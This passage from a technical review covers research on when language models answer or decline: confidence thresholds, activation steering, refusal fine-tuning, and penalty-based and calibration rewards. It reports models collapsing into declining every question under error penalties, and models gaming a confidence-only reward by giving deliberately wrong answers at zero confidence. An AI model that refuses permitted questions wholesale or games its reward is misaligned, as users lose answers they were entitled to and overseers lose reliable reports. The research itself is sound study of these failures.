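The researchers used this relationship to calculate an implicit threshold of about 77%, the confidence at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline. The exact figure is doubtful, because their printed coefficients for a statistical model with confidence as the only predictor give a threshold of 56% (2.746 divided by 4.871). GPT-4o also shifted gradually from answering to declining as its confidence fell, rather than applying a sharp cut-off.

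A high threshold is unsurprising because the model was told that it was better to be safe than sorry. It was also told that some questions might have no right answer among the options, although every question had one. Choosing the fifth option could therefore express either of two different judgements, "I don't know" or "none of these is right".

GPT-4o also withheld many correct answers by declining. Assuming it would have kept its Phase 1 answers, about 60% of those it withheld were right, compared with 69% of those it gave. Its confidence strongly influenced whether it answered, but was an imperfect guide to whether the answer was right.

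**Phase 3** tested cause and effect in Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activity the researchers could change. They selected 25 questions on which the model had strongly preferred its answer to declining and 25 on which the preference was slight. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the groups did not differ in accuracy. The researchers used the difference between the groups' average activity as the direction for high confidence, and its opposite as the direction for low confidence.

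The researchers then steered the model on 500 other questions. Without steering, it declined 28.2% of them. It declined 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The push was at most about 6% of the size of the model's activity, much smaller than in Ferrando and colleagues' steering, so Che and Li's objection to extreme values is weaker here. However, nobody has applied their copying test to this direction.

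Kumaran and colleagues next estimated how the steering worked. One route was a shift in probability from the declining option to the best of the four answers, which they call a redistribution of confidence. The other was a change in the decision rule, meaning the chance of declining at a given level of confidence. The first route accounted for 67% of the effect and the second for 26%. (The parts don't add up exactly, because the statistical model is not linear.)

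The 67% is weaker evidence about confidence than it appears. Gemma chose whichever of the five options had the highest probability, so whether it declined depended on the gap between the best answer and option 5, the option to decline. The researchers built the steering direction from that same gap, using Phase 2 trials, which already included option 5. A direction that merely made option 5 more probable would have produced a similar result. A stricter test would build the direction from Phase 1, which had no fifth option. The researchers used Phase 2 because they thought steering directions should come from the setting in which they will be applied.

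Steering also changed how willing the model was to answer much more than how well it chose which questions to answer. Its answers were 59.2% accurate when it answered a third of the questions and 53.7% accurate when it answered 93%, which means about 51% of the additional answers were right.

**Phase 4** left the models' activity alone and changed the stated threshold, from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. The models had to rate their confidence silently and decline if it fell below the threshold. GPT-4o's choices depended about equally on the threshold and on its Phase 1 confidence. The threshold at which it was as likely to answer as to decline was roughly

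1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percentage points. With 80% confidence, GPT-4o should answer at any threshold below 80%. By this formula, it was already declining half the time at a threshold of 46%. DeepSeek came much closer to the ideal, reaching the same point at 76%, and Qwen reached it at 67%.

Raising the threshold by 10 points improved the accuracy of GPT-4o's answers by only about one point. Wording mattered a lot, as in Moon's experiments. With the original instructions, Gemma rarely declined to answer until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it decline every question at 100%. This shows that Gemma can respond to a threshold, but not that it usually will.

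### What stated confidence measures

After Phase 1, Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-level scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". This resembles P(True), except that the model states a level. The table compares how well the two measures separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of rescaled answer probability |
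|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Stated confidence was barely better than chance and correlated only moderately with the answer probabilities, at about 0.3 to 0.4. Yet it helped predict which questions each model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for those probabilities, so declining depended on something besides the strength of the leading answer.

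Probes of Gemma's activity just before it answered gave similar results. They predicted both measures of confidence, explaining 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in the rescaled probability. The same probes failed when the researchers applied them before the answer options had appeared, so they were not just detecting the topic of the question. But a probe for correctness reached an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below that of the answer probability itself. It found no sign that Gemma's activity at that point held extra information about whether the answer would be right. Orgad and colleagues found more information about errors in the activity at the answer itself, which this probe did not cover.

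Gemma's activity also predicted declining well beyond what both confidence measures could explain, and the researchers don't know what the additional signal is.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, asked when a model forms its stated confidence. According to the summary in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, the model computes its confidence automatically while answering, stores it at token positions next to the answer and retrieves it when asked. The stored signal contains more than the probabilities of the words in the answer. The model therefore doesn't simply invent a number on request, but the signal could still reflect something other than correctness.

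*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) draws the conclusion in its title from an experiment on four models that answered without reasoning, including GPT-4o and the newer Gemma 4 31B. The models took two multiple-choice tests. They first answered and rated their confidence without knowing that they could later decline. They then saw their answer again and decided whether to show it to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know".

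All the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Confidence stated on the ten-level scale predicted whether a model would withhold an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13, compared with only 0.02 for the answer probabilities.

This gap could arise even if stated confidence is just a noisy estimate of being right, because if a model declines whenever its stated confidence is low, stated confidence will predict the decision very well. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the answer probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but was almost useless for predicting whether the answer was right. Some of the loss in predicting correctness was expected, since the answer probabilities were the better guide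 to correctness and removing them takes away most of what the two measures share. The remaining link with the decision is harder to explain if stated confidence is only an estimate of correctness.

In Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, activity recorded just after the model answered, before any mention of declining, predicted whether it would later keep or withhold the answer. The direction that separated answers the model would keep from those it would withhold was almost at right angles to the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones. Steering Gemma 4 along a direction for stated confidence changed how often it declined. This direction came from activity recorded before the model had the option to decline, so the experiment avoids the main weakness of the earlier steering.

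The follow-up also included four reasoning models and some questions without answer options, and the gap between commitment and correctness appeared there too. The multiple-choice format of the first experiment therefore can't fully explain the gap. Many widely used models don't reveal their answer probabilities, so stated confidence is often the only measure available to their users.

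## Training models to choose between answering and declining

Gemma's base model already had a signal for unfamiliar names, and Ferrando and colleagues inferred that later training taught the chat model to decline by building on it. Developers can also deliberately train a model to decline, either by showing it examples of refusals or by rewarding it according to whether it answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines. Both methods can reduce errors but can also make the model withhold answers it would have got right. Under some conditions, penalising errors leads the model to decline every question.

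### Learning from examples of refusal

The supervised method takes four steps:

1. Have the model answer a large set of questions whose answers the developers have.
2. Label each question "known" if the model got it right and "unknown" if it got it wrong.
3. Keep the correct answer as the target for known questions, and make "I don't know" the target for unknown ones.
4. Fine-tune the model to make these target replies more probable.

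Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this method for R-Tuning. Cheng and colleagues (2024) built similar training sets, and also trained models to prefer admitting uncertainty over giving a wrong answer. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) notes that Cheng and colleagues' training raised the share of models' answers that were correct but lowered the total number of questions they answered correctly.

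One weakness of labelling a question from a single attempt is that the label depends on chance if the model gets the question right only some of the time. The labelling rule also sets how often the model must be right for a question to count as known. For its version of R-Tuning, *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 256 answers to each question and labelled the question unknown only if all of them were wrong. Under this rule, a question that the model gets right just 1% of the time has a 92% chance of counting as known, so the model will usually be trained to answer it.

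An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, leave borderline questions out of the model's training data. They first train a probe on 10,000 trivia questions to predict, from the model's internal activity, whether the model will answer correctly. The probe draws a boundary between known and unknown questions, and a question's distance from the boundary serves as a measure of confidence. From the remaining trivia questions, they keep only the quarter furthest from the boundary. They then train the model to answer the questions on the known side and decline those on the unknown side.

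They score each model out of 100 on how well it answers questions it originally got right and declines those it originally got wrong. On new trivia questions, Llama 3 8B scored 74.4 with R-Tuning and 77.1 with their method. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries not used in training, it scored 58.7 with R-Tuning and 64.0 with their method. Qwen3-8B's gains over R-Tuning were 2.6 points on the trivia questions and 2.9 on Natural Questions.

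Some of Llama's gain came from the probe's labels rather than from dropping borderline questions. Llama scored 75.7 on trivia and 62.5 on Natural Questions when training used the labels but kept the borderline questions. For Qwen, the labels alone lowered the trivia score, so dropping borderline questions mattered more.

R-Tuning also made Llama too reluctant to answer. On Natural Questions, Llama scored 58.7 with R-Tuning and the same without it when simply told to admit uncertainty. R-Tuning made it much better at declining unknown questions (78.1 compared with 56.3) but much worse at answering known ones (47.0 compared with 61.4). An and colleagues' method recovered only about half of the loss on known questions.

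Dropping borderline questions makes the training examples cleaner, but these are the questions where the right choice depends on how harmful an error would be. A model trained only on clear cases gets no examples of what to do when it has a 60% chance of being right.

### Why training on unfamiliar facts can teach guessing

Suppose a training example gives the birthday of someone the model knows nothing about. Fine-tuning on it makes the model more likely to write that date and less likely to write "I don't know". Memorising one date does no harm, but the same adjustment can also teach the model to give a plausible date whenever a question asks for one, even when it doesn't remember the correct date.

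Wei and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct answers only, it stopped declining to answer. Across four sets of questions, its wrong answers rose from 53% to 75% of all questions, and its right answers fell from 32% to 25%. The evidence is indirect, because the training mixed facts the model knew with facts it didn't know. A cleaner test would fine-tune one copy of a model on known facts and another on unknown facts, then compare how often each guesses.

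### Rewards for right, wrong and declined answers

Reinforcement learning doesn't need questions labelled as known or unknown, because the model's own attempts show which ones it can answer. Wei and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. They use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several replies to the same question. Each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes replies with positive advantages more likely.

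Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one refusal. If the reward distinguishes only right answers from everything else, both replies get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. With three-way rewards, the refusal has an advantage of 1 and the wrong answer −1, so the model becomes more likely to decline that question. If the group instead contains a right answer and a refusal, the refusal has an advantage of −1.

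The table shows averages over four sets of questions for Llama 3.1 8B without retrieved documents. The last column uses the same scoring as the rewards, so a model that always declined would score 0.

| Method | Coverage | Errors among answers given | Right answers, as a share of all questions | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 85.2% | 62.3% | 32.1% | −20.9 |
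| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 100% | 75.2% | 24.8% | −50.3 |
| R-Tuning | 53.4% | 62.7% | 19.9% | −13.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 100% | 63.3% | 36.7% | −26.7 |
| TruthRL, three-way reward | 51.5% | 39.8% | 31.0% | 10.5 |

Llama answered about the same share of questions after R-Tuning as after TruthRL, so the two methods are easy to compare. R-Tuning reduced that share by over a third without making the remaining answers more accurate, so the model seems to have declined questions almost at random. TruthRL removed most of the errors and lost only about one right answer per 100 questions. With retrieved documents, the TruthRL model answered 63.2% of questions, and 29.7% of those answers were wrong.

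TruthRL did not always beat the always-abstain baseline. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, Llama still scored −7.7 without documents.

Suppose a model is rewarded 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. By Chow's rule, it maximises its expected reward by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. It would therefore answer a question about a drug dose with a 55% chance of being right, which is far too low.

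*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts training according to how hard each question is for the model. It calculates p̂, the share of right answers among the replies that attempt one, and adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of declining. Suppose two of eight replies decline, one is right and five are wrong. Then p̂ is 1/6, and the advantage of each refusal rises by 0.67. If five are right and one is wrong, it falls by 0.67.

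This adjustment is zero when p̂ is 0.5, so it strengthens the push on either side of TruthRL's threshold without moving the threshold. The researchers add it after GRPO has calculated the advantages. Changing the reward itself would raise the group's average reward on hard questions, which would weaken the signal from the few right answers.

TIAR's benefit over TruthRL is uncertain. TIAR did better on 17 of 31 test sets in AbstentionBench, which consists largely of questions that call for declining. In their abstract, Pan and colleagues claim the best results in five of six categories, but their results table shows TIAR alone in first place in only one category for Llama and two for Qwen. Each result comes from a single training run.

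### Training on questions that lack an answer

In Abstain-R1, Liang and colleagues train a model with 3 billion weights to decline questions that nobody could answer from the information given, such as one that asks for x² + y without defining y. The model earns part of the reward for declining and the rest for identifying what is missing.

After this training, the model refused 68.1% of the unanswerable questions on the researchers' own test, up from 9.4%. It also refused slightly more of the answerable questions, 20.4% compared with 18.8%. During training, the model lost a point for declining an answerable question. When the researchers removed that penalty, it refused 36.2% of answerable questions, and the share it got right fell from 57.2% to 46.1%. Gee and colleagues saw something similar in children, who withheld right answers after practising only on questions they couldn't answer.

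These rewards don't teach a model to recognise gaps in its own knowledge. A wrong answer to an answerable question earns 0 and declining to answer it loses a point, so the model scores best by guessing whenever it classifies the question as answerable.

### How a penalty can lead to refusing everything

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that training with a higher penalty for errors can push a model towards declining everything, even as its average reward rises. The higher penalty is meant to make the model more cautious while it continues to answer what it knows.

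A penalty of 4.5 implies a threshold of 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82. Suppose a fifth of a model's training questions are easy, with a 95% chance that it answers correctly, and the rest are hard, with a 25% chance. Answering an easy question earns 0.95 − 4.5 × 0.05 = 0.725 points on average, and answering a hard one earns 0.25 − 4.5 × 0.75 = −3.125.

| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −2.355 |
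| Decline everything | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 0.145 |

Almost all the possible improvement in average reward comes from no longer answering hard questions. A model can achieve this quickly by becoming reluctant to answer any question, but it then stops answering easy ones too. The average reward would still rise from −2.355 towards 0, so training might appear to be going well.

The model could still gain 0.145 by answering the easy questions again, but by then it has almost stopped learning. Let a be the probability that it answers a question, controlled by an adjustable number v through a = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). If answering earns m points on average, the expected reward is a × m. The rate at which this changes with v is

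a(1 − a) × m.

The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. A model that rarely answers therefore gets very little evidence that answering would be rewarded.

Developers usually add a term to keep the model near its starting behaviour. It is a small coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. If v started at v₀, the combined push on v is

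a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

The part in square brackets includes a pull back towards v₀ that grows as v moves away, but the same shrinking factor multiplies the whole expression, so the pull fades along with the reward signal.

The KL penalty is also too small to prevent the collapse. For a model that originally answered 88% of the time, the divergence for declining everything is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With β at 0.01, the penalty subtracts about 0.02 points, while declining everything gains about 2 points in the example. If the divergence were measured in the opposite direction, the penalty would grow without limit as the model stopped answering, but standard training doesn't measure it that way.

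Che and colleagues' proof needs three main conditions:

- Answering every question must lose points on average, which means that the model's average chance of being right is below the threshold.
- The questions must share the part of the model that turns its confidence into a decision, and the signal this part uses must be bounded. If each question had its own separate v, the model would learn the right choice for each one.
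- Declining must be an action that the model can take during training.

Within the class of models analysed, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse. The proof also has technical conditions that researchers can check from the records of a training run. It does not cover ordinary language models, which use the same weights to decide whether to answer and to write the answer. The collapse is not necessarily permanent, because the easy questions can eventually reverse it, though this may take an extremely long time.

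### How group normalisation moves the threshold

When answers become rare, GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes a separate problem by cancelling out the size of the penalty. Suppose the model declines in seven of eight replies and answers wrongly in the other. With a penalty of 4.5, the group's average reward is −0.5625 and its standard deviation is about 1.49, so the wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65. With a penalty of 1 or 100, the advantage is still −2.65, because the average and the standard deviation both scale with the penalty. A single right answer among seven refusals has an advantage of +2.65.

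Right and wrong answers now count equally, so training encourages the model to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, not the intended 82%. A model with a 70% chance of being right is therefore encouraged to answer, even though each attempt loses 0.65 points on average.

The threshold shifts to 0.5 only when a group usually contains no more than one answer. When the model answers more often, the threshold stays at its intended value. For questions between the two thresholds, the opposing pushes can balance when the model answers about once per group, so the number of replies in a group determines how often the model declines. Che and colleagues confirmed these predictions by exact calculation and by training a decision component with four adjustable numbers, but they did not test the shift to 0.5 by training a whole language model. Subtracting the average without dividing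 by the standard deviation avoids the shift but doesn't prevent the collapse.

### The collapse in practice

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on factual questions with a penalty of 4.5. The model usually got 80% of the training questions wrong and 20% right, much as in the example above. The first word of each reply had to show whether the model was answering or declining, so the researchers could read the exact probability of each choice.

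The researchers then tested the model on 500 other questions of the kind it usually got right. In all three runs, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps and was almost zero after 8,000. When they forced it to answer, it still got 94–97% right, so it had not lost the knowledge.

In a parallel set of runs, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median stayed at 1.000, which shows that the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

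A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps, although this model was more cautious at the start, answering only about half of the questions it could get right. It answered no questions for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. By the end, its median probability of answering the easy questions was 1.0, but the mean was 0.65, so it still declined many of them.

Che and colleagues designed their training set to meet the first condition of the proof and tested only one family of models. Arora, Liu and colleagues independently found the same failure (*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, 2026). They gave 1 point for success, 0 for an error and partial credit for declining or taking some other safe option. With a credit of 0.4, Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to decline every mathematics problem in its training set. A larger model always took the safe option in Minesweeper,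 and a small network did the same in a maze. The mathematics model could reason before deciding, so the collapse can happen even when a model isn't forced to choose with its first word.

### Published successes and the conditions for collapse

TruthRL and TIAR penalised errors without producing models that declined everything. Che and colleagues argue that this is consistent with the proof because both methods use a penalty of 1. That penalty lowers the intended threshold to 0.5, where group normalisation can't move it. It also makes answering everything less likely to lose points, especially if the training questions are carefully selected or come with retrieved documents.

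Wei and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. On CRAG, one of the four question sets, Llama and Qwen had positive average scores before training when they could use documents. Without documents, they scored −4.4 and −17.4 points per 100 questions, yet after training with TruthRL they still answered 55% and 34% of the questions. Retrieval may therefore not explain every success, but the proof doesn't show that every model with a negative starting score will collapse.

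Experiments with larger penalties provide a better test. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B for each of six penalties from 0 to 20. The task was a logic puzzle in which the model must work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. Their version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation.

With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, the models declined about 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones, and gave wrong answers to fewer than 2% of all puzzles. With a penalty of 10, the model was declining 97% of the easier puzzles by about step 80, but this fell to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model declined every puzzle and did not resume answering.

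This pattern fits Che and colleagues' first condition well. The model trained without a penalty got about 84% of the puzzles right and 16% wrong. At that accuracy, answering everything would earn 0.68 points per puzzle with a penalty of 1 and 0.04 with a penalty of 5, but lose 0.76 with a penalty of 10 and 2.36 with a penalty of 20. The near-collapse and the full collapse occurred only at penalties of 10 and 20, where answering everything loses points. The comparison is approximate because the 84% comes from a trained model, and Qwen was probably less accurate at the start of training.

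Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B in the same way, after a short warm-up. Their results on competition mathematics show that a negative average does not guarantee a collapse.

| Penalty | Coverage | Errors among answers given | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 100% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 1 | about 94% | about 7% | 6.25% |
| 10 | about 66% | 4.2% | 2.75% |

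With a penalty of 10 points for each wrong answer, answering every question would have lost about a quarter of a point per question, yet the model still answered two-thirds of the questions. It gave up about three right answers for each wrong answer it avoided. That is a worthwhile trade under so large a penalty, but it would be a poor one in ordinary use.

Mohamadi and colleagues also found that some refusals were due to chance. The puzzle model with a penalty of 1 initially got 77.5% right and declined 19.5%. When they asked it again after each refusal, up to 64 attempts in total, it got 92.5% right and declined 0.5%. About four in five of the additional answers were right, so the model would have scored higher by declining less often.

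Training a separate model for each penalty is impractical if errors matter more on some questions than on others. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore trained a single mathematics model with the penalty stated in each prompt. Its rate of declining varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 for the separate models. Moon's models also had trouble learning a general rule from stated thresholds.

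### Two ways to avoid the collapse

Che and colleagues propose training models without the option to decline. The model answers every question and reports its confidence. Once the model is in use, a separate rule withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold. The reported confidence always receives a score, so the learning signal does not disappear as the model becomes more cautious.

The Brier score alone would be a bad reward for this purpose, because a model could raise its score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and reporting zero confidence. In the researchers' version, where higher is better, a model that reports its true chance q of being right scores 1 − q(1 − q) on average, which is 0.79 at q = 0.3 but 1 at q = 0. Adding more than 1 point for each right answer removes this incentive, and the researchers added 2.

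With this training, the share of easy questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at the 0.82 threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. A single run with the 7B model reached 98%. A small added component read the model's confidence from its internal activity, so the experiments don't show whether a model could learn to state its confidence accurately in words.

Arora and colleagues keep declining as an action but change what the training maximises. If S is the probability of success, E is the probability of an error and c is the credit for declining, their objective is

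(1 − c) × log S + c × log(1 − E).

The logarithm gives each additional success more weight when successes are rare. Doubling S from 1% to 2% improves the first term as much as doubling it from 40% to 80%, so a model that almost always declines is still strongly rewarded for starting to answer again.

The new objective doesn't follow Chow's rule exactly. If the model has a fixed chance q of answering a question correctly, it maximises the objective by always answering when q is above c, and otherwise answering with probability (1 − c)/(1 − q). With c at 0.8 and q at 0.5, it would still answer 40% of the time, whereas under Chow's rule it would always decline.

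The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base at five levels of caution, each described in words in the prompt. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and right answers by only 3.1 percentage points. But the model had so few right answers to begin with that its average score at this setting was at most about 0.76, below the 0.8 it would have earned by declining every problem.

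In two comparisons, models that learned to decline during training did better on mathematics than models that learned to report their confidence and had a threshold applied to it later. Arora and colleagues' models got more problems right with fewer errors, and Mohamadi and colleagues' models did better whenever errors carried a penalty. Che and colleagues, however, recommend deciding after training when a model should decline.

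## Training confidence estimates and deciding afterwards

A developer who trains a model to decline questions has to choose a penalty for errors before training starts. Che and colleagues propose that the model instead answer every question and give its confidence, with a separate rule applying a confidence threshold afterwards. An operator can then raise the threshold for medical questions without retraining the model, and a user who wants a best guess can still get one.

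The model can state its confidence in its reply, or a second component can estimate it by scoring the answer. Either way, the threshold is useful only if the confidence is accurate on the questions people actually ask.

### Rewarding right answers and accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to answer, analyse what might be wrong with the answer, and then state a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their method is called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The reward is

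c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. The second term is the Brier score, so a model with probability p of being right does best by reporting p. Its expected reward is then

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two of the supplied paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a classifier. The classifier is a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, trained to predict whether the first copy's answers were right.

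| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other sets | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same model with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved confidence estimates with almost no loss of accuracy. When the trained model skipped the written analysis, calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, so most of the gain came from the reward. RLCR's lead over the classifier was less consistent. After training on mathematics, the classifier was better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones in mathematics (0.78 compared with 0.67), and RLCR was only slightly ahead on other subjects.

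### Why a score for confidence alone fails

The Brier score, used as a reward, gives the maximum reward to a wrong answer stated with zero confidence, and models exploit this. When Damani and colleagues removed the reward for correct answers, accuracy fell to zero, even though the model they started with was already good at the task.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this more widely in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA. With a reward for confidence alone, the model got at most 0.03% of answers right at any difficulty level on any of the four sets. Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B, trained on one version of HotpotQA, also gave up on almost every question.

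Adding a reward for right answers solves the problem only if the reward is large enough. Suppose the squared gap counts double. The expected reward for an honest attempt is then p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative when p is below 50%. A model with a 40% chance of being right loses an average of 0.08 points by trying, but loses nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

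| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers and doubled Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled score, accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions, as the formula predicts. The same reward hardly reduced accuracy on one of the mathematics sets but reduced it to zero on the other. The theory identifies unsafe rewards but doesn't predict when a model will exploit them.

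Training a model to give up when its confidence is below 50% resembles selective abstention at a 50% threshold. But the model then doesn't give its best guess, so nobody can apply a lower threshold later. Even Damani and colleagues' reward gives a model little incentive to attempt a hard question, since an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 points on average. This may be why Qwen3-4B still declined 25% of the hard questions after training with that reward, compared with 6% after training that rewarded only right answers.

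Tan and colleagues also had to repeat three runs in which average confidence settled at about 10%. In one reply, the model wrote that its answer came directly from a source, then gave a confidence of 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. It had probably treated the scale as 0 to 10.

### Averaging over every threshold

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at the same reward in a different way. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics questions, each stating a random threshold, with a matching penalty for errors. The model hardly adjusted to the threshold, and it declined to answer too often even at 0, where wrong guesses are not penalised.

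They then had the model state its confidence, applied the threshold outside the model, and rewarded it with its average score over all possible thresholds. If all thresholds are weighted equally, this average equals Damani and colleagues' formula. Giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 punishes confident errors more severely. Tan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every reward that encourages both honest confidence and best effort is an average of this kind, and that these rewards differ only in how they weight the thresholds and in fixed amounts added for right and wrong answers.

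On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very difficult mathematics problems, the trained model's AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.79 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Its accuracy was also slightly higher, at 39.5% compared with 36.1%. The researchers also tried estimating confidence with the critic, a network that some reinforcement learning methods already train to predict a reply's reward. Its prediction at the end of a reply gave an AUROC of 0.88 and was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence.

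### Whether confidence training harms the answers

Training the same weights both to answer and to estimate confidence may make a model worse at answering. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B only to answer correctly, and trained a small separate network to predict from the model's internal activity whether each answer was right. The network learned from replies that the main training had already produced and graded, so it needed no extra sampling. It added about 0.2 milliseconds to a 372-millisecond reply.

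On five mathematics tests, the separate network had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.86 for RLCR. The difference in accuracy was larger, with RLCR 9.9 percentage points lower. Damani and colleagues had found that RLCR reduced accuracy by less than one point, with other models and training data. Ni and colleagues ran this competing method themselves, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but a developer can't assume that confidence training won't lower accuracy.

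Discrimination may also get worse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that RLCR and two similar methods improved calibration during training while AUROC fell. The models tried few different confidence values for each question, so training had few alternatives to reinforce. A model can reduce its calibration error just by moving every report towards its average accuracy, as Learner A did in the earlier example. Fine-tuning the models beforehand roughly doubled the number of values they tried, and both calibration and discrimination improved.

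### Learning to decline or learning to select

Terven and colleagues tested both approaches on Qwen3-14B. A correct answer earned 1 − t points, a wrong answer lost t points, and declining to answer scored 0. This is the usual penalty rule with every score multiplied by 1 − t.

For the first approach, they used reinforcement learning to teach the model to answer or decline at stated thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%. They compared four variants:

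- The basic variant sampled eight replies at a time, compared them in two groups of four, and always showed a given question with the same threshold.
- Another compared all eight replies together.
- A third also showed each question with all three thresholds.
- The last matched the third, but kept the penalty fixed whatever threshold the question stated.

For the second approach, the original model wrote four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions. The researchers trained a selector to predict from the question and answer whether the answer was right. The selector was a copy of Qwen3-14B with a small set of added weights. They rescaled its output using another 500 questions.

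They trained each variant and the selector three times with different random seeds. The table shows averages at thresholds of 65% and 85%, which the reinforcement learning had not used. NQ-Open consists of real search queries, and neither approach used it for training.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | Errors among answers | Points per 100 questions | NQ-Open coverage | Errors among answers | Points per 100 questions |
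|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold stated | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.12 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.86 |
| Trained, groups of four | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.94 | 12.8% | 55.6% | −3.81 |
| Trained, groups of eight | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.12 | 12.5% | 54.1% | −3.56 |
| Trained, eight, all thresholds | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.91 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.25 |
| Trained, eight, all thresholds, fixed penalty | 46.3% | 31.0% | −2.67 | 23.4% | 58.5% | −7.69 |
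| Filter using rescaled P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.42 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.08 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.25 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.20 |
| Decline everything | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector let through more answers than the P(True) filter, and a smaller share of them were wrong. It scored higher with every seed, by an average of 1.83 points per 100 questions (99% interval 1.04 to 2.59). Using the selector's training labels only to rescale P(True) did not improve the score. The selector had therefore learned to distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than P(True) did, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78.

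Almost all of the rise in coverage occurred at the stricter threshold of 85%, where the filter let through two of 2,000 answers and the selector let through 21%. At 65%, both let through about 40% of answers, but 16% of those the selector let through were wrong, compared with 23% for the filter.

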